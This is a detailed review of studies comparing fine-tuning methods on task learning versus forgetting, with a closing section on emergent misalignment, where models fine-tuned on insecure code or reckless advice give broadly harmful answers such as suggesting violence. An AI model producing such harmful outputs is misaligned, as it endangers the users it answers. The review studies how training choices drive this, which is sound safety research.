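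For a developer, lower learning rates only help if the model can still learn the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that smaller rates reduced the damage to general abilities with comparable performance on the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* tested this recommendation on a task that requires new knowledge, answering questions about invented authors, and got a much less favourable result:

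| Model and method | Task accuracy | Change in general abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 53.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT at a small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 52.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT at a small rate | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3 | −1.2 |

At the small learning rate, Qwen3-4B gained only 12.3 points, compared with 30 under ordinary SFT. The task probably matters, since the model cannot already know facts about invented people.

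These rows do not trace a frontier for SFT, because the researchers swept each baseline's settings but reported only the checkpoint with the best validation score on the new task, regardless of forgetting. An SFT setting that scored 80% might have forgotten 8 points or 2, and the table does not show which. FINCH is ordinary SFT except that it lowers the learning rate when the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. Its results therefore suggest that SFT can learn new facts with little forgetting, but that a uniformly small learning rate is a poor way to achieve this.

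### Two rules for choosing a setting

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing each method's hyperparameters by both learning and retention. For a method A with hyperparameters λ, they define

Δ_L(A, λ) = new-task accuracy after fine-tuning − new-task accuracy before

Δ_R(A, λ) = average accuracy on older abilities after − the same average before

so that −Δ_R is forgetting. Their main rule chooses the λ that maximises the sum

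U(A, λ) = Δ_L(A, λ) + Δ_R(A, λ)

Their other rule sets a forgetting budget ε and chooses the λ that gives

the largest Δ_L(A, λ) such that −Δ_R(A, λ) ≤ ε

In the invented sweep, the sum is 7 at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, then 14, 18, 15, 13 and 5 at the higher rates. The rule therefore selects 3 × 10⁻⁵. With a budget of 2 points, the selected rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and with a budget of 3 points, it is again 3 × 10⁻⁵.

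The sum gives a point on the new task the same weight as a point of average older ability. Few developers would choose that weighting, and the averaging can hide a serious loss in one ability. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, the SFT setting with the highest sum lost 1.4 points on average across nine abilities, but instruction following fell by 9.0 points while coding improved by 5.8.

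The sum also doesn't match the methods on either learning or forgetting, so a method can score higher by learning more or by forgetting less. The budget rule compares methods at a common limit on forgetting, which is the reverse of matching on task performance. Its weakness is that a small change in the limit can add or remove a whole hyperparameter setting from the comparison.

Testing every setting on nine abilities takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues used their chemistry results to select three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests), and found that these led to the same choices as all nine on their other two tasks. They also tried a binary search over learning rates, going lower if forgetting exceeded 2 points and higher otherwise, which needed 4 runs per task instead of 21. The chosen setting was as good as the best in the grid on two tasks and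 2.7 points worse, by the sum, on the third. They also looked for warning signs in training itself, but neither the distance the weights moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished severe forgetting from mild.

### SFT against self-distillation

The main comparison in the study is between SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). SDFT learns from the same example answers as SFT, but indirectly. The model being trained, the student, writes its own answer to a question. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also sees the example answer. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

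loss = E [ Σₜ KL( π_teacher(· | x, example, ŷ₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π_student(· | x, ŷ₍<ₜ₎) ) ]

where ŷ is the answer the student wrote to question x, and the sum runs over its tokens.

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions (Science), software tool calls (ToolUse) and questions from the American bar exam (MBE). They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes for each method, with three seeds per setting. In points, the chosen settings gave:

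| Task | SFT, best sum: gain / forgetting | SDFT, best sum: gain / forgetting | Gain at a 2-point budget: SFT / SDFT | Gain at a 3-point budget: SFT / SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 | 34.6 / 31.2 | 35.6 / 36.0 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 | 25.1 / 27.1 | 28.5 / 28.5 |
| MBE | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 | 7.3 / 8.6 | 7.3 / 18.5 |

On Science and ToolUse, SFT did about as well as SDFT. Choosing the Science setting by task accuracy alone would have raised SFT's gain by 2.2 points and its forgetting by 7.1 points, and would have raised SDFT's forgetting by 3.2 points. Tuning only for accuracy would therefore have shown a larger advantage for SDFT.

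On the bar exam, SDFT is clearly better. The SDFT setting chosen by the sum rule learned more and forgot less than the SFT setting chosen the same way. At a 3-point budget, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3, but the size of this advantage is sensitive to the budget, since SDFT gained only 8.6 points at a 2-point budget. SDFT still did better than SFT at that budget. It also did better with a 14-billion-parameter model, where it gained 24.6 points and forgot 3.0, while SFT gained 19.9 and forgot 5.3. Many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gains partly measure recall.

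SDFT had an extra hyperparameter, the speed at which the teacher follows the student. The researchers tried two values of it, so SDFT had 42 candidate settings and SFT had 21. If all the settings were equally good, the best of 42 would beat the best of 21 by about 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. That advantage is too small to explain the bar exam result, and it makes SFT's ties on the other tasks slightly more impressive. SDFT also took 1.9 times as much compute to train, so a search with equal compute would have given it fewer candidates.

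However, SDFT was easier to tune. It had a broader range of learning rates between mild and severe forgetting on all three tasks. Someone who can do only a few runs may therefore do better with SDFT, even on a task where the best SFT setting is just as good.

The study's best-known comparison comes from ToolUse, where the two SFT settings were 1.03 points apart on the task and 9.27 points apart in retention. ToolUse also has the weakest test, with only 97 questions. One question is worth 1.03 points, so the two settings differed by a single question on average over three seeds. The standard error of one score near 66% is about 4.8 points. Comparing the settings on the same questions cancels some of this noise, but their true task performance could still differ by several points.

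Joshi and colleagues also used those 97 questions both to choose settings and to report results, because splitting so few seemed too noisy. The reported ToolUse gains are probably somewhat too high for both methods as a result. For Science and the bar exam, they used separate questions for choosing and reporting. The 9.27-point difference in retention comes from much larger tests, so it is harder to attribute to luck. Most of it comes from instruction following, where scores were 69.9% with the milder setting and 40.1% with the harsher one.

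### Reinforcement learning against tuned SFT

SDFT is on-policy, but it learns from example answers and not from a reward, so a tie between SDFT and SFT does not tell us how SFT compares with RL. Joshi and colleagues tested RL in only four cases, all with Llama models and all from the experiments in *Retaining by Doing*. The harsh SFT settings approximate that paper's baselines:

| Model and task | Harsh SFT: gain / forgetting | Mild SFT: gain / forgetting | GRPO: gain / forgetting |
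|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Milder hyperparameter settings removed at least 80% of SFT's forgetting in every case. They reduced the gain on IFEval by 4.4 points for the larger model and 1.6 for the smaller one, but increased the gain on MMLU. Most of the forgetting that *Retaining by Doing* attributes to SFT on these tasks therefore comes from the settings rather than from SFT itself.

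GRPO still has an advantage on the smaller model. On MMLU, it learned more than mild SFT and forgot less, and on IFEval it forgot 3.6 points less but also gained 3.0 points less. On the larger model, the two are roughly level on MMLU, while on IFEval GRPO gained 3.2 points more and forgot 0.4 points more. The researchers varied SFT's learning rate and batch size from case to case but kept GRPO's the same, so a tuned GRPO might do better.

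The four cases also leave out the tasks on which RL had the largest advantage. Joshi and colleagues omitted Countdown because the released SFT answers contain no reasoning steps, and they did not repeat the mathematics experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues. On Countdown, Llama 8B gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 25.5 with SFT. SFT would have to learn much more to close that gap, even if it caused no forgetting.

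Poor tuning is a less convincing objection to Shenfeld and colleagues' results because they swept the settings of both methods and compared frontiers. Yet their chemistry results seem to conflict with those of Joshi and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues report that SFT could not reach high accuracy without substantial forgetting in models with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues used questions from the same collection and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 33.9% to 68.6% with only 1.4 points of forgetting. They used a batch size of 16, two epochs and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ that gradually fell during training. Shenfeld and colleagues list the same combination in their SFT grid.

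Differences in the example answers and the tests of older abilities may explain part of the disagreement. The two groups may also be describing different parts of a similar curve. In both sets of results, SFT causes little forgetting up to a certain accuracy, then much more for each further gain. If RL can pass that point with little forgetting, its advantage matters mainly to people who need the extra accuracy. To find out, researchers would have to sweep RL and SFT on the same model and tests, include a reasoning task with full worked answers, and rerun the settings on each frontier with new seeds.

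## Comparing adapters: LoRA, its variants and full fine-tuning

Methods that forget less have often learned less too, and LoRA is a familiar example. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, sweeping the learning rate separately for each. They trained the model on code and on mathematics, either by continued pretraining (up to 20 billion tokens of text from the field) or by instruction tuning on questions with answers. They measured learning with HumanEval (164 programming problems) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on HumanEval and 54.5% on the common-sense and science tests, while LoRA at rank 256 scored 22.4% and 61.7%.

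Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at equal learning by plotting older abilities against new ones for models trained for different lengths. Each model completed its own learning-rate schedule, so every point on the curves is a finished model.

| Training data | Best score, full fine-tuning | Best score, LoRA at rank 256 | Forgetting at equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | LoRA forgets less |
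| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7 | 49.8 | LoRA forgets less |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | roughly equal |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 64.2 | 63.4 | full fine-tuning forgets slightly less |

At equal scores, LoRA had an advantage over full fine-tuning on code but not on mathematics, so Biderman and colleagues found it difficult to conclude that the two methods offer fundamentally different trade-offs.

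The curves also have gaps. In mathematical pretraining, full fine-tuning rose to 29.3% with no extra forgetting, but LoRA has no scores above 20.3% to compare. In code, LoRA at the more usual ranks of 16 and 64 never reached the higher scores. There was only one model for each combination of length and rank. Each curve varies the length of training at a fixed learning rate, so the curves don't show whether full fine-tuning at a lower rate would have forgotten less on code.

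Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning can depend on the learning rate. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but in a sweep on RoBERTa, LoRA forgot more at large learning rates. LoRA's forgetting can also be substantial in absolute terms. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduced it by roughly 4 points by penalizing changes to weights that matter for older tasks. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model then learned less, or learned more slowly, so comparisons of this method also need to match runs on new-task performance.

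### How published comparisons tune their adapters

Researchers have published many LoRA variants since 2021, usually claiming that they beat the original. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 papers used a single fixed learning rate, and that only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together.

Their experiments on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, show that the ranking of two methods can depend on the learning rate they share. PiSSA is a LoRA variant that starts A and B from the largest components of the original weight matrix, found by singular value decomposition. At a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, PiSSA scored 19.5% on mathematics and plain LoRA 15.7%. At 1.1 × 10⁻³, LoRA scored 19.8% and PiSSA 15.5%. With each at its best rate, PiSSA scored 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%. A paper that compared them at only one shared rate could have reported a lead of about 4 points for either method,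 depending on the rate.

Lee and colleagues did not measure forgetting, and they note that some variants may still cause less of it. If tuned adapters reach similar task scores, forgetting may be more useful to compare.

Li and colleagues reviewed a different set of papers, although it also happens to number 64. They started from the methods in PEFT, a widely used software library from Hugging Face, and looked for four controls in each paper's main comparisons between a proposed method and its principal baseline:

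| Control | Documented | Clearly missing | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable model, data, exposure to data, adapted layers and number of trained weights | 25 | 10 | 29 |
| Candidate learning rates stated for both methods | 13 | 0 | 51 |
| Repeated training of both methods, with the resulting uncertainty | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| At least three learning rates tried per method, with the choice made on separate validation data | 7 | 4 | 53 |

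A paper counted as documenting a control if at least one of its main comparisons did so, yet no comparison met all four. Many entries are marked "unclear", which limits what we can conclude, because many of these researchers may have tuned their methods properly without reporting it. The review also relied on two AI-assisted readings of the papers, with disagreements checked against the originals. It does not estimate how better controls would have changed the rankings.

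### Six adapters, each with its own learning rate

Li and colleagues then ran the kind of experiment they had found to be rare. Besides LoRA and PiSSA, they tested four adapters:

- DoRA learns the size and the direction of weight vectors separately.
- MiLoRA resembles PiSSA but starts from the smallest components of the weight matrix.
- OFT rotates the weights.
- HRA reflects them.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, giving all six methods roughly equal numbers of trainable weights. They ran each method at five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, with three seeds per rate. For mathematics, they also used three adapter sizes. They chose each method's learning rate by accuracy on 1,000 development questions for mathematics, or by loss on held-out answers for code, and then tested the chosen models on other questions. They measured forgetting as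 the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia articles, in nats per token.

The results for Llama on code show why tuning alone does not match runs on task performance. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems with stricter tests than the original HumanEval and MBPP.

| Method | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | Rise in general-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.71 | 50.79 | 0 |
| LoRA | 36.99 | 54.76 | 0.011 |
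| DoRA | 37.80 | 56.08 | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.57 | 55.64 | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.80 | 54.06 | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.02 | 54.41 | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.45 | 53.88 | 0.043 |

PiSSA forgot about four times as much as LoRA. Its perplexity (e raised to the loss) rose 4.4%, compared with 1.1% for LoRA. Whether PiSSA also learned more depends on the benchmark. It scored 3.5 points higher than LoRA on HumanEval+, so some of its extra forgetting may have come with extra learning. But it scored 0.9 points lower on MBPP+, and by that measure extra learning cannot explain the extra forgetting.

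How closely PiSSA and LoRA match depends on how the benchmarks are combined. PiSSA solved on average about 66 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems and 204 of the 378 MBPP+ problems, while LoRA solved 61 and 207. Counting every problem equally, they nearly match, at 49.8% for PiSSA and 49.4% for LoRA. Counting the two benchmarks equally gives 47.2% and 45.9%. The order on MBPP also depends on how strict the tests are. LoRA leads on MBPP+, but when Li and colleagues graded the same programs with the original, weaker tests, PiSSA led by 66.1% to 65.9%.

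A PiSSA model that scored about 37% on HumanEval+ would help, but the researchers ran these benchmarks only on the models they had selected. They measured loss on held-out coding answers for all 180 coding runs, though, and matching on that loss would be reasonable because the six methods share their data and training objective.

MiLoRA and DoRA are easier to compare. They tied on HumanEval+, and MiLoRA scored 2 points lower on MBPP+ but forgot roughly two-thirds more. Neither result is evidence that MiLoRA forgot more because it had learned more. DoRA scored higher than LoRA on both benchmarks but also forgot slightly more, so the table doesn't show which of the two has the better trade-off.

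### Best score, equal learning rate and frontier

Li and colleagues compare forgetting in three ways, and only the frontier comparison matches the methods on task performance.

**Each method at its best task score.** With learning rates chosen for the task, LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. Of the 12, six are in mathematics, two are in coding, and four involve teaching an image generator to draw a particular cat. This comparison is useful to someone who tunes for the task and accepts whatever forgetting follows. But it doesn't match the methods on task score, and their scores differ, as they do for Llama on code. Some of LoRA's wins are also weak evidence. LoRA forgot least on Qwen coding, but all the methods barely changed the model there, with none gaining more than 1.5 points on either benchmark or raising the general-text loss by more than 0.005.

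This comparison can be misleading even where the tuned scores are close. In mathematics on Qwen, all 18 selected combinations of method and size scored between 82.6% and 83.9% on the test, while their forgetting ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. Plain LoRA produced both the lowest and the highest forgetting. The learning rate selected on the development questions was 10⁻⁵ at rank 14 and 10⁻³ at rank 7. The two models scored 83.2% and 83.1%, but the one with the higher rate forgot about twelve times as much. When accuracy varies this little, small differences on the development questions can lead to very different learning rates, and the forgetting attributed to a method depends heavily on which rate is selected.

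The selected models on Llama mathematics are more informative. At the largest size, OFT, LoRA and DoRA happened to reach nearly the same accuracy, at 71.8%, 71.9% and 72.0%. OFT forgot less than the other two, with its loss rising by 0.037, compared with 0.049 for LoRA and 0.051 for DoRA. PiSSA had lower accuracy and more forgetting than LoRA at all three sizes.

When all six methods used the same learning rate and size, PiSSA caused the most forgetting in all 29 complete mathematics comparisons and all 10 coding comparisons. This is a warning for anyone who replaces LoRA with PiSSA and leaves the rest of the training script unchanged, but it isn't evidence that PiSSA causes more forgetting for the same amount learned. On Qwen3-0.6B, where PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's, Lee and colleagues found that the loss curves about ten times more sharply around PiSSA's starting weights.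 The same learning rate is therefore effectively higher for PiSSA than for LoRA.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues plotted development accuracy against forgetting for every learning rate and size together, with 89 settings for Qwen and 90 for Llama. No PiSSA setting was on the combined frontier for either model, so for every PiSSA setting, another method had one that was at least as accurate and forgot no more. This comparison is matched, and it is much stronger evidence that PiSSA has a worse trade-off than the results at equal learning rates are.

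The best method is less clear from the frontier. LoRA and DoRA both appear on it repeatedly, DoRA reaches the highest accuracy on both models, and many of Llama's points come from OFT. The number of points is a poor measure of a method's advantage, because two settings with nearly identical results can both be on the frontier. The claim that LoRA "most consistently limits forgetting" is based mainly on the models chosen for their task scores. When the researchers chose each learning rate using two seeds and measured forgetting on the third, LoRA still had the least forgetting in 8 of the 12 settings, so luck in picking rates is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, this check does not make the task scores equal.

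The learning-rate grid also stopped too low for HRA. On Llama mathematics, HRA's best learning rate was the highest one tested at all three sizes, so the researchers tried higher rates in a follow-up. With 32 reflections, its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.4%, and its forgetting more than doubled, from 0.052 to 0.113. The original grid had therefore understated how much HRA forgets at its best score. HRA's selected rate for Llama coding was also the highest in the grid, and the researchers report no follow-up at higher rates for that task, so its modest forgetting in the coding table may also be due to a learning rate that was too low.

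### One shared learning rate and one run per setting

Huang and colleagues reached a different conclusion with their PEFT-Arena benchmark, where OFT had the best frontier among the adapters. According to Li and colleagues, the SFT runs behind that result used the same learning rate for all the adapters, with only one run per setting.

Several of the published results are hard to interpret for that reason. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, with adapters grouped by their approximate number of trained weights:

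| Method | Trained weights (millions) | Gain on mathematics (points) | Change in general abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFT, block size 32 | 18 | 11.63 | −2.60 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20 | 7.17 | −7.75 |
| OFT, block size 64 | 36 | 10.93 | −11.00 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 | 9.57 | −12.06 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 81 | 10.07 | −8.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 7,610 | 15.33 | −12.74 |

OFT learned more and forgot less than LoRA in both size groups, so its better retention is not a result of learning less. But its lead in retention shrinks from 5.2 points in the smaller group to 1.1 in the larger. Doubling OFT's block size lowered its general ability by 8.4 points with no gain in mathematics, whereas doubling LoRA's rank from 16 to 32 recovered 3.3 points. With only one run per setting, these changes could be effects of adapter size or differences between individual runs. The mathematics score is also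 coarse, because it is the unweighted average of three tests, one of which has only 30 questions, each worth 1.1 points of the average.

PiSSA's poor results seem to come from a badly suited learning rate. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on mathematics lowered its mathematics score from 27.8% to 0.7% and its general score from 53.0% to 9.7%. Li and colleagues found that tuned PiSSA scored about 70% on school mathematics with a larger Llama model. The models, data and tests all differ, so the contrast does not prove that the learning rate caused the collapse, but PiSSA's need for a lower rate makes it a likely cause. Plain LoRA also finished below the original model's mathematics score on Llama-3.2 at all four ranks, so its forgetting there did not come with any improvement in mathematics.

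On the same benchmark, full fine-tuning had a better trade-off than LoRA at rank 16 in two cases where forgetting was nearly equal, although Huang and colleagues describe it as the method with the most severe forgetting. On Qwen mathematics, full fine-tuning lost about as much general ability as LoRA but gained 5.8 points more on the task. On medical questions, it gained 7.3 points and lost 12.6, while LoRA gained 1.5 and lost 12.1. LoRA may have had the wrong learning rate, since Biderman and colleagues found that its best rates were about ten times higher than those for full fine-tuning.

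Learning rates may not fully explain the disagreement over OFT, because the two groups also measured forgetting differently. Huang and colleagues tested instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues used loss on encyclopedia text. In their image experiments, Li and colleagues show that the choice of measure can affect the comparison even after tuning. They taught an image generator 28 objects, one at a time, and the LoRA and OFT models reproduced the objects about equally well. On unrelated prompts, LoRA's pictures stayed closer to the original model's at all four adapter sizes. But OFT did better at three of the four sizes when they measured the generator's error in predicting how to remove noise from ordinary photographs.

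## Comparing the safety side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add harmful behaviour as well as remove old abilities. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to someone who needed money quickly. Researchers call broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it with wrong advice about health, law, money and car repair, and with RL as well as SFT.

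Training harder on such data usually produces more misalignment, so the confound is the same as with forgetting. Matching runs on task performance is harder than it is for forgetting, because the trained task may itself be harmful and because the misalignment score is much less reliable than a test score.

### A harmful task and an uncertain score

Matching runs on task score is useful even when the task is harmful, such as writing insecure code, because it shows whether two regimes that taught the task equally well also spread harmful behaviour equally far beyond it. But the task and the side effect can overlap. A model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will do badly on general safety questions, so matching on the task also partly equalises the side effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overlap by dropping test questions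 from the same subject area as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no requests for malware.

The usual score comes from a judge, a second language model that rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Following Betley and colleagues, most researchers count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Domingues and colleagues used two judges, which agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each agreed less well with a human annotator (about 0.6), which suggests that two judges can share the same mistakes. However, the human-labelled set deliberately included many difficult cases.

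Incoherent answers cause a further problem, because researchers treat them differently when they calculate the rate. Here are two invented checkpoints from one run:

| Checkpoint | Answers | Coherent | Coherent and misaligned | Share of all answers | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1,000 | 900 | 72 | 7.2% | 8% |
| Later | 1,000 | 600 | 60 | 6% | 10% |

Whether misalignment falls or rises here depends on whether it is measured as a share of all answers or only of coherent ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of all answers, while Domingues and colleagues use the share of coherent ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) replaces incoherent answers with new samples, which gives a rate close to the share of coherent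 answers. Readers can convert one rate into the other if a paper also reports the share of incoherent answers.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on secure code as a control, using two seeds (one model lacks results for the second). The models then completed 240 sentence openings three times each, and a judge rated the completions from 0 to 10. They measured misalignment as the secure model's average rating minus the insecure model's.

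The difference at the end of training was significant in 7 of 23 combinations of open model and seed. For these seven, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which it was *not* significant:

| Model | Seed | Final difference | Last checkpoint without a significant difference | Share of task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | step 8 | 100.0% |
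| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | step 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | step 28 | 87.2% |

Stopping early retains an average of 93% of the achievable gain, with each run's own final score as the maximum. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early avoids misalignment with little loss of task performance.

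That conclusion treats "not significant" as "not misaligned", but whether a difference is significant depends on how precise the test is. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a final difference of 2.29 with p = 0.010 implies a standard error of about 0.9. If the test at step 36 was equally precise, a difference of up to about 1.7 would not have been significant and would have been counted as safe. A difference of 1.7 is larger than either Qwen3-235B run showed at the end of training.

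A standard error of 0.9 is also too large for the stated sample. Ratings between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most about 5, so with 720 completions per model the standard error cannot exceed 5 × √(2/720) ≈ 0.26. At least one of the two models must have had at most about 70 usable completions. This is probably because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions labelled as code, and a base model trained on code may well continue an ordinary sentence with code.

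Choosing the *last* non-significant checkpoint adds another bias. Suppose that four later checkpoints are all misaligned and that each is tested independently, with an 80% chance of detecting the misalignment. The chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and a misaligned checkpoint is then selected as safe. This seems to have happened in a similar analysis of truthfulness, where the last "safe" checkpoint was step 40 of 43 in two runs that ended significantly less truthful than their controls. Noise around the 5% threshold is a more likely explanation than a collapse in truthfulness over the final three steps.

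The evidence for DeepSeek-V3.1 is better because it does not depend only on a p-value. With seed 100, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply.

The task score may also have saturated. DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 200 had reached 100% by step 8 and then trained for more than 30 further steps. Saturation would also make the code runs harder to compare with medical training. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, and the last safe checkpoints came at 38.6% of progress on average. That figure measures progress by training loss, whereas the 93% for code measures it by task score, and loss can keep falling after a score has levelled off. Misalignment still came sooner in the medical runs when measured in steps, with the last safe checkpoints at steps 1 to 4.

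Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved a checkpoint every 5 steps, but the steps in the table are all multiples of 4 and none is a multiple of 5. This is probably a slip in the description and doesn't change the percentages, but it leaves readers unsure how long after the last safe checkpoint the misalignment might have begun.

A checkpoint that passes the standard test may still fail a harder one. When Schreiber and Goldstein instructed models to be malicious, evil or insecure, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and far above the secure-code model's 21% to 27%. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 came closer to its secure-code model. When told to be evil, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code model and 74% for the fully trained one. Forgetting can also begin early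 in training, so a checkpoint that is safe by either test may have lost other abilities.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave no access to intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the difference from the secure-code model fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. This is close to a matched comparison of two learning rates, and it shows that misalignment can be cut substantially with very little loss in task score. A comparison at equal loss could settle whether the run with the lower learning rate had also learned less in ways the score doesn't measure.

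### Misalignment at equal training loss

On the online forum LessWrong, Jason describes such a comparison of optimisers, which he carried out with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies each gradient directly, while Adam, Lion and Muon reshape the update first. The main sweep combined four sizes of Qwen3, four optimisers, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes. The misalignment rate was lowest with Muon and highest with Lion, a sevenfold difference.

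Runs with a lower training loss were more misaligned, but misalignment still differed substantially between optimisers at the same loss. Learning rate and batch size seemed to affect misalignment only by changing the final loss. Matching on training loss is reasonable here because the optimisers used the same data and objective. The comparison would be more convincing with a held-out score as well, since two optimisers could reach the same training loss with different amounts of memorisation.

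Jason traces part of the difference to the shape of the LoRA update. Adam and Lion concentrated the change in a few directions in weight space, while Muon spread it almost evenly. Penalising concentrated updates made Adam and Lion runs much less misaligned, and with Adam it removed all the misalignment caused by insecure code. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between optimisers because the penalty changes one feature of the update and leaves the training loss nearly the same.

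However, this explanation is incomplete. Lion with the penalty was still much more misaligned than Muon. SGD had the most concentrated updates, yet the penalty made it worse. The SGD runs also ended with far higher losses and better alignment than the others, which left little common range for comparison. Jason tested the optimisers only in their default configurations.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment in Qwen and Phi models generally rises as training loss falls. To look for a training method that would teach a model as much with less harm, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. They reported the largest gap in safety score between any two runs where the safer run also had the lower training loss.

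With 24 test questions on harmful behaviour, the largest gap was 15.7 points out of 100. It fell to 9.6 points with 50 questions, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with all 320, so most of the original gap was probably noise. Comparing misalignment at equal loss therefore requires many more questions than the eight or so that early studies often used.

The judge's instructions mattered even more. On 200 everyday questions, the same models averaged 34 out of 100 when the judge rated alignment with human values and 68 when it rated harmlessness. For harmlessness, the judge was instructed that gibberish is not harmful in itself, whereas incoherence tends to lower the alignment rating.

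The finding on schedules is compatible with Jason's on optimisers, because a schedule changes the size of the steps at each stage, while an optimiser also changes their direction. The schedule finding does contrast with Rofin and colleagues' result that higher learning rates caused more forgetting at the same training loss. Misalignment and forgetting may respond differently to the learning rate, but the studies also used different models, data and ranges of learning rate.

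### More learning with less misalignment

Varying the size of the LoRA adapter gives a case where the confound would work in the opposite direction. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Misalignment rose up to a rank of about 50 and then fell.

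Above that peak, the adapters that learned the task better were less misaligned, so their lower misalignment can't be explained by their having learned less. If misalignment grows during training, stopping the larger adapters early to match the rank-48 adapter's loss would probably widen the gap in misalignment. Cundy suggests that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the specific skill and instead strengthens a general tendency the model already has, such as a malicious persona.

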